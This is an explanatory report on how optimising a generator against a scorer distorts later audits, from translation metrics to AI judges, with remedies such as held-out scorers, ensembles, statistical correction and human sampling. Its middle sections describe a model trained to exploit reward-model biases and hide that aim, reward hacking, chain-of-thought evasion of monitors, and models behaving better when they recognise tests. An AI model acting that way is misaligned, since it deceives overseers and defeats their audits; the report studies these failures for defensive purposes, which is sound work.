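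Rewriting the answers didn't help on this test, where the gap was 18.7 points. It had made judges agree more with each other in the earlier experiment, but here it didn't make GPT-4 agree more with people. The two experiments used different models and data, so the contrast isn't conclusive. Correcting GPT-4's scores with a held-out set reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

Leakage was smallest for questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger for writing and programming, where several answers can be good. A judge's own preferences can affect its scores more when correctness alone doesn't determine them.

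### From imitation to rewards

Li and colleagues also tested training on a judge's verdicts, which is closer to what translation developers do with a quality estimator than imitating the judge's writing is. They first trained students on answers written by people, then had each teacher choose the better of two candidate answers and trained the students on those preferences. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for imitation.

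This is encouraging, but picking the better of two is very mild selection. Li and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, which repeats the selection over many rounds. In Gao and colleagues' reward-model experiments, the gap between score and quality widened as optimisation went on, so a small effect after one round of preference training is weak evidence that the effect would stay small over a long run.

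Shy-hunyuan-MT, which Tencent trained partly on a GEMBA judge's scores, comes closer to that case. For English–Czech, the two GEMBA judges in WMT's automatic ranking still scored Gemini 2.5 Pro higher, as people did, though one did so only narrowly. Sharing a prompt therefore seems to have done less harm than sharing a family of metrics, but these judges ran on different models from the one that supplied the reward. Using the same judge to select and evaluate outputs can do a lot of harm, as Prometheus 2 and InstructScore showed for translation.

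### Models that make the same mistakes

Two models can be alike even if neither learned from the other. To find out whether this matters, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, needed a measure of similarity that doesn't simply reward accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree often, even if their mistakes are unrelated. If only right and wrong count, the agreement to expect by chance is

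0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The measure asks how much of the remaining room for agreement the models use:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. The score is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones. Goel and colleagues extended this older formula to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to take the models' confidence into account.

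Nine judges then graded answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. Each judge decided whether a written answer was right without seeing an answer key. The models' real accuracy and their similarity to each judge were measured using the same questions in multiple-choice form.

Judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that could arise because better models both resemble good judges and deserve higher scores. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and still statistically significant for all nine. For example, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 passed 71% of answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 67% from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, although on the multiple-choice questions the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the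 Llama model 51%.

A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it will tend to pass a wrong answer that it would have given itself, even if it has no preference for a familiar style. Leaving the generator out of the jury therefore won't prevent this if the remaining judges would make the same mistakes.

In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on data labelled by models with 1 to 3 billion. Across 12 pairs and 15 tasks, the larger models' accuracy rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, surpassing that of the smaller models. The larger models gained more on tasks where they differed more from the smaller ones. A scorer that resembles the generator may therefore be a poor choice for training as well as for the audit.

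### Better judges, more shared errors

Goel and colleagues' most worrying result is that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after adjusting for chance agreement. They sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each one was to models from other developers in the same group. The trend held in each subject area of the two benchmarks they used. Harder questions explained little of it, and using an unconventional architecture, Mamba, didn't seem to avoid it.

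These were open models from early 2025 or before, answering multiple-choice questions, and the trend may have changed since. Goel and colleagues also did not show that similarity causes favourable grading. That would have required making a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

If the trend continues, more accurate scorers won't necessarily make audits much more reliable. In the earlier model of selecting the best of 20 candidates, a second scorer whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the first scorer's overstated the gain by 0.66 points. Suppose the next generation of scorers has half the error variance, but the correlation between their errors rises to 0.8. The second scorer would still overstate the gain by 0.61 points, because the two scorers share most of the remaining errors.

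### A model that had read about its scorers

A translation system finds a blind spot in its scorer by trial and error during training. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a chat model information about its scorers' blind spots in advance. They trained it to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so.

The model first read invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models. The documents claimed that reward models gave higher scores to film recommendations, numbers with unnecessary decimal places and chocolate in recipes, whether or not they suited the request. Further training then encouraged the model to exploit most of these biases, but left a few out. The model exploited the omitted ones as well, so what it had learned extended beyond the specific biases it was trained to exploit.

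Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The exercise can't show how much each kind of access contributed, because there were only four teams and the weights and data were supplied together. The training data was probably unusually revealing, since it described the flaws the model was exploiting. A generator that had found a blind spot through ordinary optimisation would leave no such description.

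Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and released the model so that others could test auditing methods on it. The model also exploited five biases kept out of its training. Training on preferences spread the behaviour to these five biases better than training by imitation did.

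Before the replica was trained to conceal its aims, an automated interviewer could get it to explain that reward models favoured certain habits. After that training, it almost never admitted this, even when the interviewer already had the information. Two indirect methods from the original study also failed on the replica. In that study, having the model write the user's side of the conversation had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it describe the assistant in the third person had done so in 11.4%.

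Looking inside the model was more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. One feature became active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, recommended a film or used needless decimals. The same feature was active on the documents about reward models, which suggests that the model had linked these habits to the content of those documents.

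An auditor might have missed this feature, though. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the objective when they examined the 20 most active features, and this one also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects. They did not run a new contest between teams, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

The result weakens the protection that a held-out scorer provides. Keeping a reward model out of training prevents the generator from discovering the reward model's flaws by trial and error, but the generator can still learn about them from published research, which describes reward models' flaws in detail.

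### Keeping the reasoning out of the reward

Many current models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer or act. An auditor can read this reasoning, which a translation system doesn't provide. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring it for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. An agent may plan in its chain of thought to cheat on a task and then produce work that looks honest.

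A model's reasoning is useful for auditing only as long as it reflects what the model is doing, and training against a monitor can make it less informative about the model's behaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call the opportunity to monitor this reasoning fragile and recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

Some developers therefore try to keep the chain of thought out of the reward. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one of the proposal's guidelines is that automated graders should not be able to see the model's reasoning.

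This separates the channels but allows the same scorer for both. A model judge could grade answers during training and read the reasoning during an audit, and the audit might still be informative because the reward had never depended directly on the reasoning. But the judge would not recognise a problem it didn't understand, whichever channel it read.

The separation can also fail by accident, even at a company that is trying to maintain it. During some reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models, graders that contributed to the reward had also been grading the chain of thought. OpenAI discovered this by checking what its graders had received, which an outside auditor usually can't do. It presented evidence that the grading had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with the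 analysis.

### Pressure on a channel that nobody grades

Training can change a model's reasoning even if graders never see it, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer. Any reward for good answers also makes the reasoning that led to them more likely.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports a test of whether models can change how they reason when instructed to, for example by working through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, success rates across more than 13 models ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, and most were below 10%. The same models followed such instructions in their final answers between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time. In one case, GPT-5.2 flagged its own use of a forbidden word and then used the word four more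 times.

Low control is good news for auditors, but training might still gradually remove a word that a model fails to avoid on request. The effect of reinforcement learning on control is also unsettled. The study found that reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers reduced control more than tenfold. Eight months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. Differences in the models or the kind of training may explain the conflicting results, but a developer can't assume that more reinforcement learning will keep the reasoning readable.

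The later study also found that better base models could solve more problems without writing out any reasoning. This gives a monitor less to read, whether or not anyone has graded the models' reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to get harder to monitor as they become more capable.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitorability checks both during training and before deployment. These checks are useful, but developers could also end up optimising for them. If a company trained several versions of a model and released the one with the best monitorability score, some of that version's lead would be luck, as with the best of 20 translations. The effect should be small when there are only a few versions.

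Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, challenge the idea that developers should leave a model's reasoning alone during training. They reward reasoning that helps a reader predict the model's output. The reward uses no monitor or human labels, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular judge. The method improved monitorability in all three models they tried it on. Each model's reasoning had become less readable in a different way, in one case through training against a monitor.

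It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been damaged. This evidence is good but not entirely independent of the training, because the reward measures something close to what this test does, which is how well a monitor predicts outputs from the reasoning. A more demanding test would look for harmful intentions that the output doesn't reveal.

### Where translation stops being a guide

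The arithmetic of selection doesn't depend on the task, so it applies to answers to medical questions as much as to translations. Li and colleagues' comparison with human preferences and Goel and colleagues' results on accuracy suggest that related judges also share errors outside translation, but the size of the effects there is much less certain.

Translation has an unusually good outside check, because a bilingual person can compare each statement in the output with the source, as professional annotators routinely do. Many requests to a chat model have no source text to compare against, and people may reasonably disagree about which advice is better. Mathematics and programming are often easier to check than translation, because a known answer or a set of tests can settle whether the output works. Interference with a judge should therefore be easiest to expose on mathematics and programming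 tasks and hardest on open-ended ones.

Human labels are also more useful for common errors than for rare ones. Kovacs and colleagues needed only 400 source texts per language pair to show that reranking with MetricX-QE made translations worse. A safety evaluator may be looking for something much rarer. If an agent does serious harm in a share p of tasks, the number of tasks needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is about

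n ≈ 3 / p

For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, that means reading transcripts from 30,000 tasks, and each may be far longer than a paragraph. A scorer could screen them first, but with the 80% recall and 10% false-alarm rate from the earlier example, only about one in 1,250 flagged transcripts would contain the failure.

Rare failures also make correlated error hard to measure. Two judges can agree with people on almost every ordinary answer and still both miss the one kind of failure that matters. Their overall correlation wouldn't reveal this shared error, and an evaluator who has never seen such a failure can't test them on it.

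A more basic difference is that a capable model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In the translation experiments, the scores were misleading, but the translations were the ones users would get. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, an audit will find misbehaviour in only 0.1% of tests. A held-out scorer would not correct that figure, even if it scored every output correctly.

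In the available figures, telling models that they are being monitored has only a small effect. It raised their control over their reasoning by at most four percentage points in the study of controllability. The models were following instructions in that study, so the result doesn't show that they would hide anything unprompted.

OpenAI's September guidelines, as The Indian Express describes them, nevertheless call on developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested and to set thresholds that block further progress. If a developer responds to a failed check by training the model until it no longer mentions tests, the training might remove only the mentions, lowering the score while the model can still recognise when it is being tested.

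## Ways to keep an audit informative

Remedies for metric interference address scores that overrate a generator's outputs, not models that behave better when they detect a test. A developer can keep one scorer out of development, average several scorers, correct the scores statistically, retrain the scorer as the generator changes, or pay people to score a sample of outputs. Human scoring is the only one of these remedies that still helps when all the available automatic scorers make the same mistakes.

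### A scorer that nobody optimises

The developer uses a held-out scorer only for the audit, and not for training, data selection or output selection. The scorer takes few resources to run, but holding it out means giving up what may be a better training signal. It also takes discipline, because a developer who compares ten versions of a generator on the scorer and releases the best one has begun to optimise for it.

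A held-out scorer helps more when its errors are less correlated with the optimised scorer's. In the simple model of selection, this correlation, ρ, is also the share of the overstatement that remains with the held-out scorer. An evaluator can estimate ρ from outputs that people have scored by putting both scorers on the human scale, subtracting the human score from each scorer's score, and correlating the two sets of differences.

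Annotators' own errors distort this check. If an annotator is too harsh on one output, both scorers look too generous on it. Suppose the annotator's errors vary as much as each scorer's. Two scorers with unrelated errors would then appear to have an error correlation of 0.5. To remove the distortion, two people can score each output independently. If a and b are their scores, and s₁ and s₂ are the scorers' scores, then

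ρ = cov(s₁ − a, s₂ − b) / √[cov(s₁ − a, s₁ − b) · cov(s₂ − a, s₂ − b)]

Here cov is the covariance across outputs. Each annotator's errors enter only one side of each covariance, so they cancel out on average. The formula still misses any mistake that the annotators and both scorers share, such as scoring fluent mistranslations too generously.

The outputs should come from the optimised generator, because ordinary outputs may include very few of the kind that optimisation makes common. If people have scored outputs from before and after optimisation, the evaluator can also measure the remaining overstatement directly:

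share remaining = (held-out scorer's gain − human gain) / (optimised scorer's gain − human gain)

In the example with 20 candidates, this is (1.98 − 1.32) / (2.64 − 1.32), or 0.5.

### Held-out metrics and Tower-v2

Pombal and colleagues tested held-out metrics on the 2024 WMT contest, where Tower-v2 had used COMET to choose its outputs. They compared Tower-v2 with the other systems in 11 language pairs and measured each metric's soft pairwise accuracy.

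For each pair of systems, a statistical test on the human scores gives a p-value, pₕ. It is close to 0 if the scores strongly favour the first system and close to 1 if they strongly favour the second. The same test on the metric's scores gives pₘ. Soft pairwise accuracy is the average over all pairs of

1 − |pₕ − pₘ|

If pₕ is 0.02 and pₘ is 0.40, the metric favours the right system but with far less certainty, and the pair counts as 0.62. If the metric favours the wrong system with high certainty, the pair counts as close to 0. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) caution in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that p-values don't measure the size of a difference, so this score is only a rough measure of agreement.

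The last column covers only the comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were among the strongest systems:

| Metric | All pairs with Tower-v2 | Strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET (used by Tower-v2) | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |

A good held-out metric has to be both accurate and independent of the metric used for optimisation. None of the held-out metrics did better than COMET, even though Tower-v2 had optimised for COMET. The three neural metrics are probably too closely related to COMET. chrF is the least related, but it is much less accurate, so its independence was of little use.

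Pombal and colleagues suggest that contest organisers could divide metrics into one group for development and another for evaluation. They add that the separation would rarely be clean, and that banning the evaluation metrics from training isn't enough unless the organisers know how the two groups are related.

### Averaging several scorers

An ensemble makes each scorer's individual mistakes matter less. Suppose k scorers each have error variance ve, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

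ve · (1 + (k − 1) · ρ) / k

With ve at 1 and ρ at 0.5, five scorers reduce the variance to 0.6, and no number of scorers can reduce it below 0.5. These are the results of using such an ensemble to pick the best of 20 candidates:

| Scorers in the ensemble | Gain in true quality | Overstatement of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 1.48 | 0.89 |
| Unlimited | 1.52 | 0.76 |

This fits what Eisenstein and colleagues found for reward models in 2023. Ensembles reduced reward hacking, in which a generator exploits flaws in its reward, but didn't eliminate it, because the models in an ensemble shared some of their errors.

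An ensemble is less useful for auditing a generator that has already been optimised. Suppose the developer optimised the generator against one scorer, and the auditor averages ten others whose errors each have a correlation of 0.5 with that scorer's. The average overstates the gain by 0.66, the same amount as any one of the ten would. Averaging reduces random variation in the audit but not the error that the ten share with the developer's scorer.

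The Tower-v2 comparisons support this. Pombal and colleagues combined chrF, COMETKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX using WMT's automatic ranking method from that year, and the ensemble's soft pairwise accuracy was 0.8199, slightly below COMET's. A second ensemble, trained on the previous year's human scores to combine the metrics, reached only 0.8080. Its accuracy dropped most in English–German, even though its training data included human scores for that language pair.

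More flexible ensembles have done better elsewhere. Zhang, Vasselli and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Meta-Metrics*, trained a small neural network to predict human scores from the scores of a varied set of metrics, including BLEU, COMET, MetricX and a model judge built on Qwen3. They used WMT data from 2021 to 2024 for training and the 2025 contest for testing, with translations from English into Czech, Chinese, Japanese and Ukrainian:

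| Scorer | Segment accuracy | Soft pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.562 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3 judge | 0.352 | 0.768 |
| Neural network ensemble | 0.576 | 0.787 |
| Linear ensemble | 0.481 | 0.373 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 0.559 | 0.851 |

The neural network combined COMET's strength on segments with the judge's strength on systems. The linear ensemble, which gave each metric a fixed weight, ranked systems far worse than either metric alone, so a badly fitted ensemble can be worse than its members. Zhang and colleagues also tried varying the weights by type of source text, such as news or social media, but this didn't improve the neural network.

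A single strong judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still beat the ensemble at ranking systems. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the systems being ranked, and human judges usually ranked it first, so any tendency to overrate its own translations would have made it look like a better judge than it was.

Zhang and colleagues warn that an ensemble can learn its members' quirks. For example, if one metric scores literal translations of speech too highly, the ensemble may learn to rely on that quirk because it happens to predict the scores in the training data. Running every metric also takes more compute than running one. A developer who chooses outputs with an ensemble, as Kovacs and colleagues did, can't use its members for the audit.

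### Correcting the metric with MintAdjust

Pombal and colleagues proposed a statistical correction called MintAdjust. It estimates what the optimised metric's score would have been if the usual relationship between metrics had still held. For Tower-v2 and COMET, it works like this:

1. Take translations that no metric helped to choose. Pombal and colleagues used Tower-v2's greedy translations of the test set. Score each one with COMET and with chrF, COMETKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX.
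2. For each language pair, train a random forest to predict the COMET score from the other four. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 1,000, each of which asks at most four yes-or-no questions about the scores.
3. Score the translations in the contest with the four other metrics, and use the forest's prediction in place of the actual COMET score. Pombal and colleagues did this for every system, so that all the scores stayed comparable.
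4. Average the predictions to get a corrected score for each system.

Suppose one of Tower-v2's selected translations has a COMET score of 0.90. If greedy translations with similar scores on the other four metrics usually had a COMET score of 0.86, the corrected score is about 0.86.

The method needs no human scores and little computation. But the auditor must know which metric the developer optimised and have translations from at least one system that didn't use it. The correction also relies on the other metrics being less distorted than COMET. The forest learns to predict COMET scores, so it tends to rely most on the metrics that behave most like COMET, which are also the most likely to repeat COMET's mistakes.

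Over all pairs that included Tower-v2, MintAdjust reached a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.8278, compared with 0.8277 for uncorrected COMET. Among the strong systems, it reached 0.6846, compared with 0.6775. The first difference is negligible and the second is small, with at most 32 comparisons behind it. The published version of the paper gives the same figures as the preprint, along with results for each language pair that show why the overall average hardly moved:

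| Language pair | COMET | MintAdjust |
|---|---|---|
| English–Japanese | 0.548 | 0.602 |
| English–Hindi | 0.916 | 0.935 |
| English–Spanish | 0.694 | 0.706 |
| English–Chinese | 0.902 | 0.900 |
| English–Ukrainian | 0.814 | 0.715 |

MintAdjust did better than COMET in seven of the 11 language pairs, equally well in two and worse in two. The loss in Ukrainian cancelled out almost all the gains, and an auditor couldn't have known about it in advance.

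The choice of input metrics made more difference than the correction did. In the next table, the simple ensemble rescales each metric's scores for individual segments and averages them. Both versions of MintAdjust use the same input metrics as the ensemble but learned from different translations:

| Input metrics | Simple ensemble | MintAdjust, from Tower-v2's greedy translations | MintAdjust, from all other systems |
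|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 0.8190 | 0.8278 | 0.8347 |
| Reference-based only | 0.8457 | 0.8512 | 0.8656 |
| Reference-free only | 0.8199 | 0.8199 | 0.8199 |
| Word or character overlap only | 0.5605 | 0.6074 | 0.6505 |

The best result, 0.8656, is well above COMET's 0.8277. But the simple ensemble had already reached 0.8457 with the same reference-based metrics, so the correction added only about 0.02. Pombal and colleagues also tried 18 configurations on the same test data and this was the best of them, so some of its lead is probably luck.

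MintAdjust did no better than the simple ensemble when it used only reference-free metrics. A company that relies on quality estimators because it has no reference translations would therefore have gained nothing from the correction. The method also has not been tested on a generator trained by reinforcement learning, where the distortion might be larger. Pombal and colleagues say further research needs more datasets that combine interference with human judgments.

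### Retraining the scorer as the generator changes

Optimisation leads a generator to produce outputs unlike those its scorer learned from. A developer can then retrain the scorer on the new outputs. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RIVAL*, using subtitles translated from Chinese into English at the Chinese video company Bilibili.

In one study, researchers trained a reward model with 72 billion parameters on pairs of translations, one by GPT-4o and one by Qwen2.5-7B, the generator they wanted to improve. The reward model learned to score the GPT-4o translation higher and did so for 99.5% of pairs. They then trained the generator with GRPO to raise the reward. The reward kept rising, but GPT-4o's grades for the translations rose and then fell. Some translations included sentences that weren't in the source.

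The reward model's 99.5% accuracy was no protection, because the model only had to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from those of one version of Qwen2.5. Training then changed the generator, so that distinction no longer applied to its output.

RIVAL therefore works in rounds. After each round, the updated generator translates the source texts again, and the reward model learns to score GPT-4o's translations above these new ones. Li and colleagues also mix in translations from earlier rounds, so that the reward model doesn't forget the flaws it has already learned to penalise. The generator then trains against the updated reward model. These are the results for subtitles:

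| Training | GPT-4o's average grade | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| Imitating GPT-4o's translations | 3.46 | 65.89 |
| RIVAL, first round | 3.26 | 65.22 |
| RIVAL, second round | 3.68 | 66.27 |
| RIVAL, third round | 3.53 | 66.49 |

The first retraining of the reward model gave a clear improvement. After the second, GPT-4o graded the translations lower, with accuracy falling from 3.28 to 3.06, while COMETKiwi's score kept rising. A developer who audited only with COMETKiwi would have released the third version. GPT-4o isn't an independent judge here either, because it wrote the translations the generator was learning to match, and it gave its own translations 4.00.

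Li and colleagues suggest that the rewards let the generator explore too freely. For news translation, they had the reward model also predict BLEU scores, which keeps the generator's output closer to the wording of the references. Before this change, BLEU for English–Chinese had fallen over successive rounds from 33.3 to 30.1 while COMETKiwi rose. With the added prediction, BLEU rose from 34.8 to 39.4 and COMETKiwi from 69.1 to 72.6. However, because the generator was now training on an approximation of BLEU, BLEU was no longer an independent check on this apparent improvement.

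Retraining the scorer closes the blind spots the generator has already found, but the next round of training then rewards the generator for finding new ones. Retraining also limits what the scorer can reward. RIVAL's reward model, for example, learns to score GPT-4o's translation above the generator's every time, even when the generator's is better.

Retraining has further drawbacks for an audit. Scores from different versions of the scorer aren't directly comparable, so the developer can't use them to track progress over time. The evaluator has to measure recall and the false-alarm rate again after every update. The newest scorer has also been used in training, so it can't serve as a held-out scorer, however much it has improved.

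### Combining scores with human labels

Human scores avoid these problems but are expensive. Prediction-powered evaluation makes them go further by using the scorer on every output and people on a random sample. In its simplest form, the estimate is

estimated quality = scorer's mean on all outputs + mean of (human score − scorer's score) on the sample

The second term measures how much the scorer overrates or underrates the outputs. Suppose a generator has produced 10,000 translations and the scorer's mean is 84 out of 100. People score five of them:

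| Translation | Human | Scorer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 92 | −2 |
| 2 | 70 | 85 | −15 |
| 3 | 88 | 84 | +4 |
| 4 | 60 | 82 | −22 |
| 5 | 82 | 87 | −5 |
| Mean | 78 | 86 | −8 |

The estimate is 84 − 8 = 76. The human scores alone would have given 78, but the scorer's mean is 86 for these five and 84 overall, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average. Five labels are far too few for a real audit, but the calculation is the same for 500.

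The method saves labels because the differences usually vary less than the human scores. In the table, their variance is about a third lower. A poor scorer could make them vary more than the human scores, so the evaluator multiplies the scorer's scores by a weight, λ, in both parts of the formula. If the scorer is useless, λ should be close to zero, which leaves only the human scores. With the best possible λ, the estimate is at least as precise as one from human scores alone.

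Gao and colleagues adapted the method to compare two translation systems. For each source text, they take the difference between the systems' human scores and the difference between their automatic scores. When there are many unlabelled texts for each labelled one, the share of human labels saved is approximately

saving = (correlation between the human differences and the automatic differences)²

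They tested this on WMT data from 2022 to 2024. These are the savings for four of the six datasets, averaged over all pairs of systems:

| Dataset | Best metric | Best saving | COMETKiwi | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 10.1% | 1.3% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET | 9.3% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | COMETKiwi | 18.6% | 18.6% | 0.3% |

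An audit that would otherwise need 1,000 labelled texts would therefore need between 814 and 907 with the best metric, which is a modest reduction. To halve the number of labels, a metric's differences would need a correlation of 0.71 with the human ones, whereas a 15.5% reduction corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39.

The choice of texts often matters more than the choice of metric. When annotators scored different texts for each system instead of the same ones, the variance of the human-only comparison rose by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. An auditor should therefore have people score both systems on the same texts before choosing a metric to add.

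The greater benefit of prediction-powered intervals is accuracy. Gao and colleagues repeatedly drew small samples from the data and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the difference between two systems. Intervals calculated from a GEMBA judge's scores alone were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

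The standard significance test can produce too many false positives when the sample is very small. In simulations with 20 labelled texts and no real difference between the systems, it reported a significant difference in up to 12.3% of cases instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which randomly reverses the signs of the differences many times to see how often chance alone would produce such a large result, stayed close to 5%. It is safer when there are few labels, although it is somewhat less likely to detect a real difference.

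### Where the labelled sample must come from

The labels correct the scorer only if the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same system. An auditor who measures the scorer's error before optimisation and applies the correction afterwards will miss the error that optimisation added.

Suppose the developer in the last example optimises the generator against the scorer. The mean score rises from 84 to 92, but the average overrating grows from 8 points to 15. Subtracting the old overrating of 8 gives 84, an apparent improvement of 8 points over the original 76. Subtracting the overrating of 15 measured on a new sample gives 77, so the real improvement is only 1 point.

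With a new sample, the estimate remains unbiased even if the developer used the same scorer as the reward. But interference makes the scorer less useful. In the earlier example of picking the best of 20, selection reduced the correlation between score and quality from 0.71 to 0.46. The saving in labels when estimating a single system's average quality would therefore fall from 50% to about 21%. An auditor can make up for that with more human scores or a better scorer.

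The method's estimate also reflects any mistakes the annotators make, such as overlooking fluent mistranslations. An average can hide a rare but serious failure, so a random sample isn't enough on its own.

In the earlier example, 225 of the 10,000 translations produced after training were bad, and 200 of those were in the estimator's blind spot. A random sample of 200 would contain only about four or five bad translations. If all the blind-spot errors were among the 1,000 highest-scoring translations, a sample of 100 from that group would contain about 20 of them. That would be enough for the auditor to recognise a pattern, such as literal translations of slang.

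The auditor can't simply add the high-scoring sample to the random one, because the combined sample would over-represent high-scoring translations. To estimate the overall share of bad translations, the auditor has to weight each group by its size. Here, the estimate is 0.1 times the share among the top 1,000 plus 0.9 times the share among the rest.

### A procedure for auditors

An auditor with access to the developer's records could combine these remedies as follows.

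1. **Record every use of each scorer.** List the scorers that filtered data, ranked preference pairs, supplied rewards, chose outputs, selected references or decided which version to release. For each one, note its base model, its training data and any prompt or rubric. Include the models that wrote training answers, since a judge can overrate a generator that learned from it.

2. **Hold one scorer out.** Choose it before development starts, and decide in advance when to run it. Among reasonably accurate scorers, prefer the one whose errors have the lowest correlation with those of the scorers in use, as measured on outputs that two people have scored.

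3. **Compare score gains across families.** Score the generator with and without the optimisation, and divide each scorer's gain by the standard deviation of its scores on the unoptimised outputs. Suppose the optimised scorer gains 0.8 standard deviations, its relatives 0.5 and an unrelated scorer nothing. Interference is then a likely explanation, and the audit needs more human labels. Similar gains everywhere are reassuring but don't rule out an error that all the scorers share.

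4. **Label a random sample.** Have people score both versions on the same inputs, without telling them which version is which, and calculate the prediction-powered estimate. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points at the usual 5% level, the number of inputs needed is about 7.8 · σ² / δ², where σ is the standard deviation of the differences between the two versions' human scores. If σ is 20 points and δ is 3, that is about 350 inputs, or 300 with a scorer that saves 15%.

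5. **Label a sample of high scorers.** Draw it from the optimised generator's outputs and look for kinds of error that the scorer misses. If 100 randomly chosen high-scoring outputs contain no serious error, the true share in that group is probably below 3%. If they contain several of the same kind, add a direct check for it and search the rest of the outputs.

6. **Draw new samples after each round of optimisation.** The figures from the previous round no longer apply.
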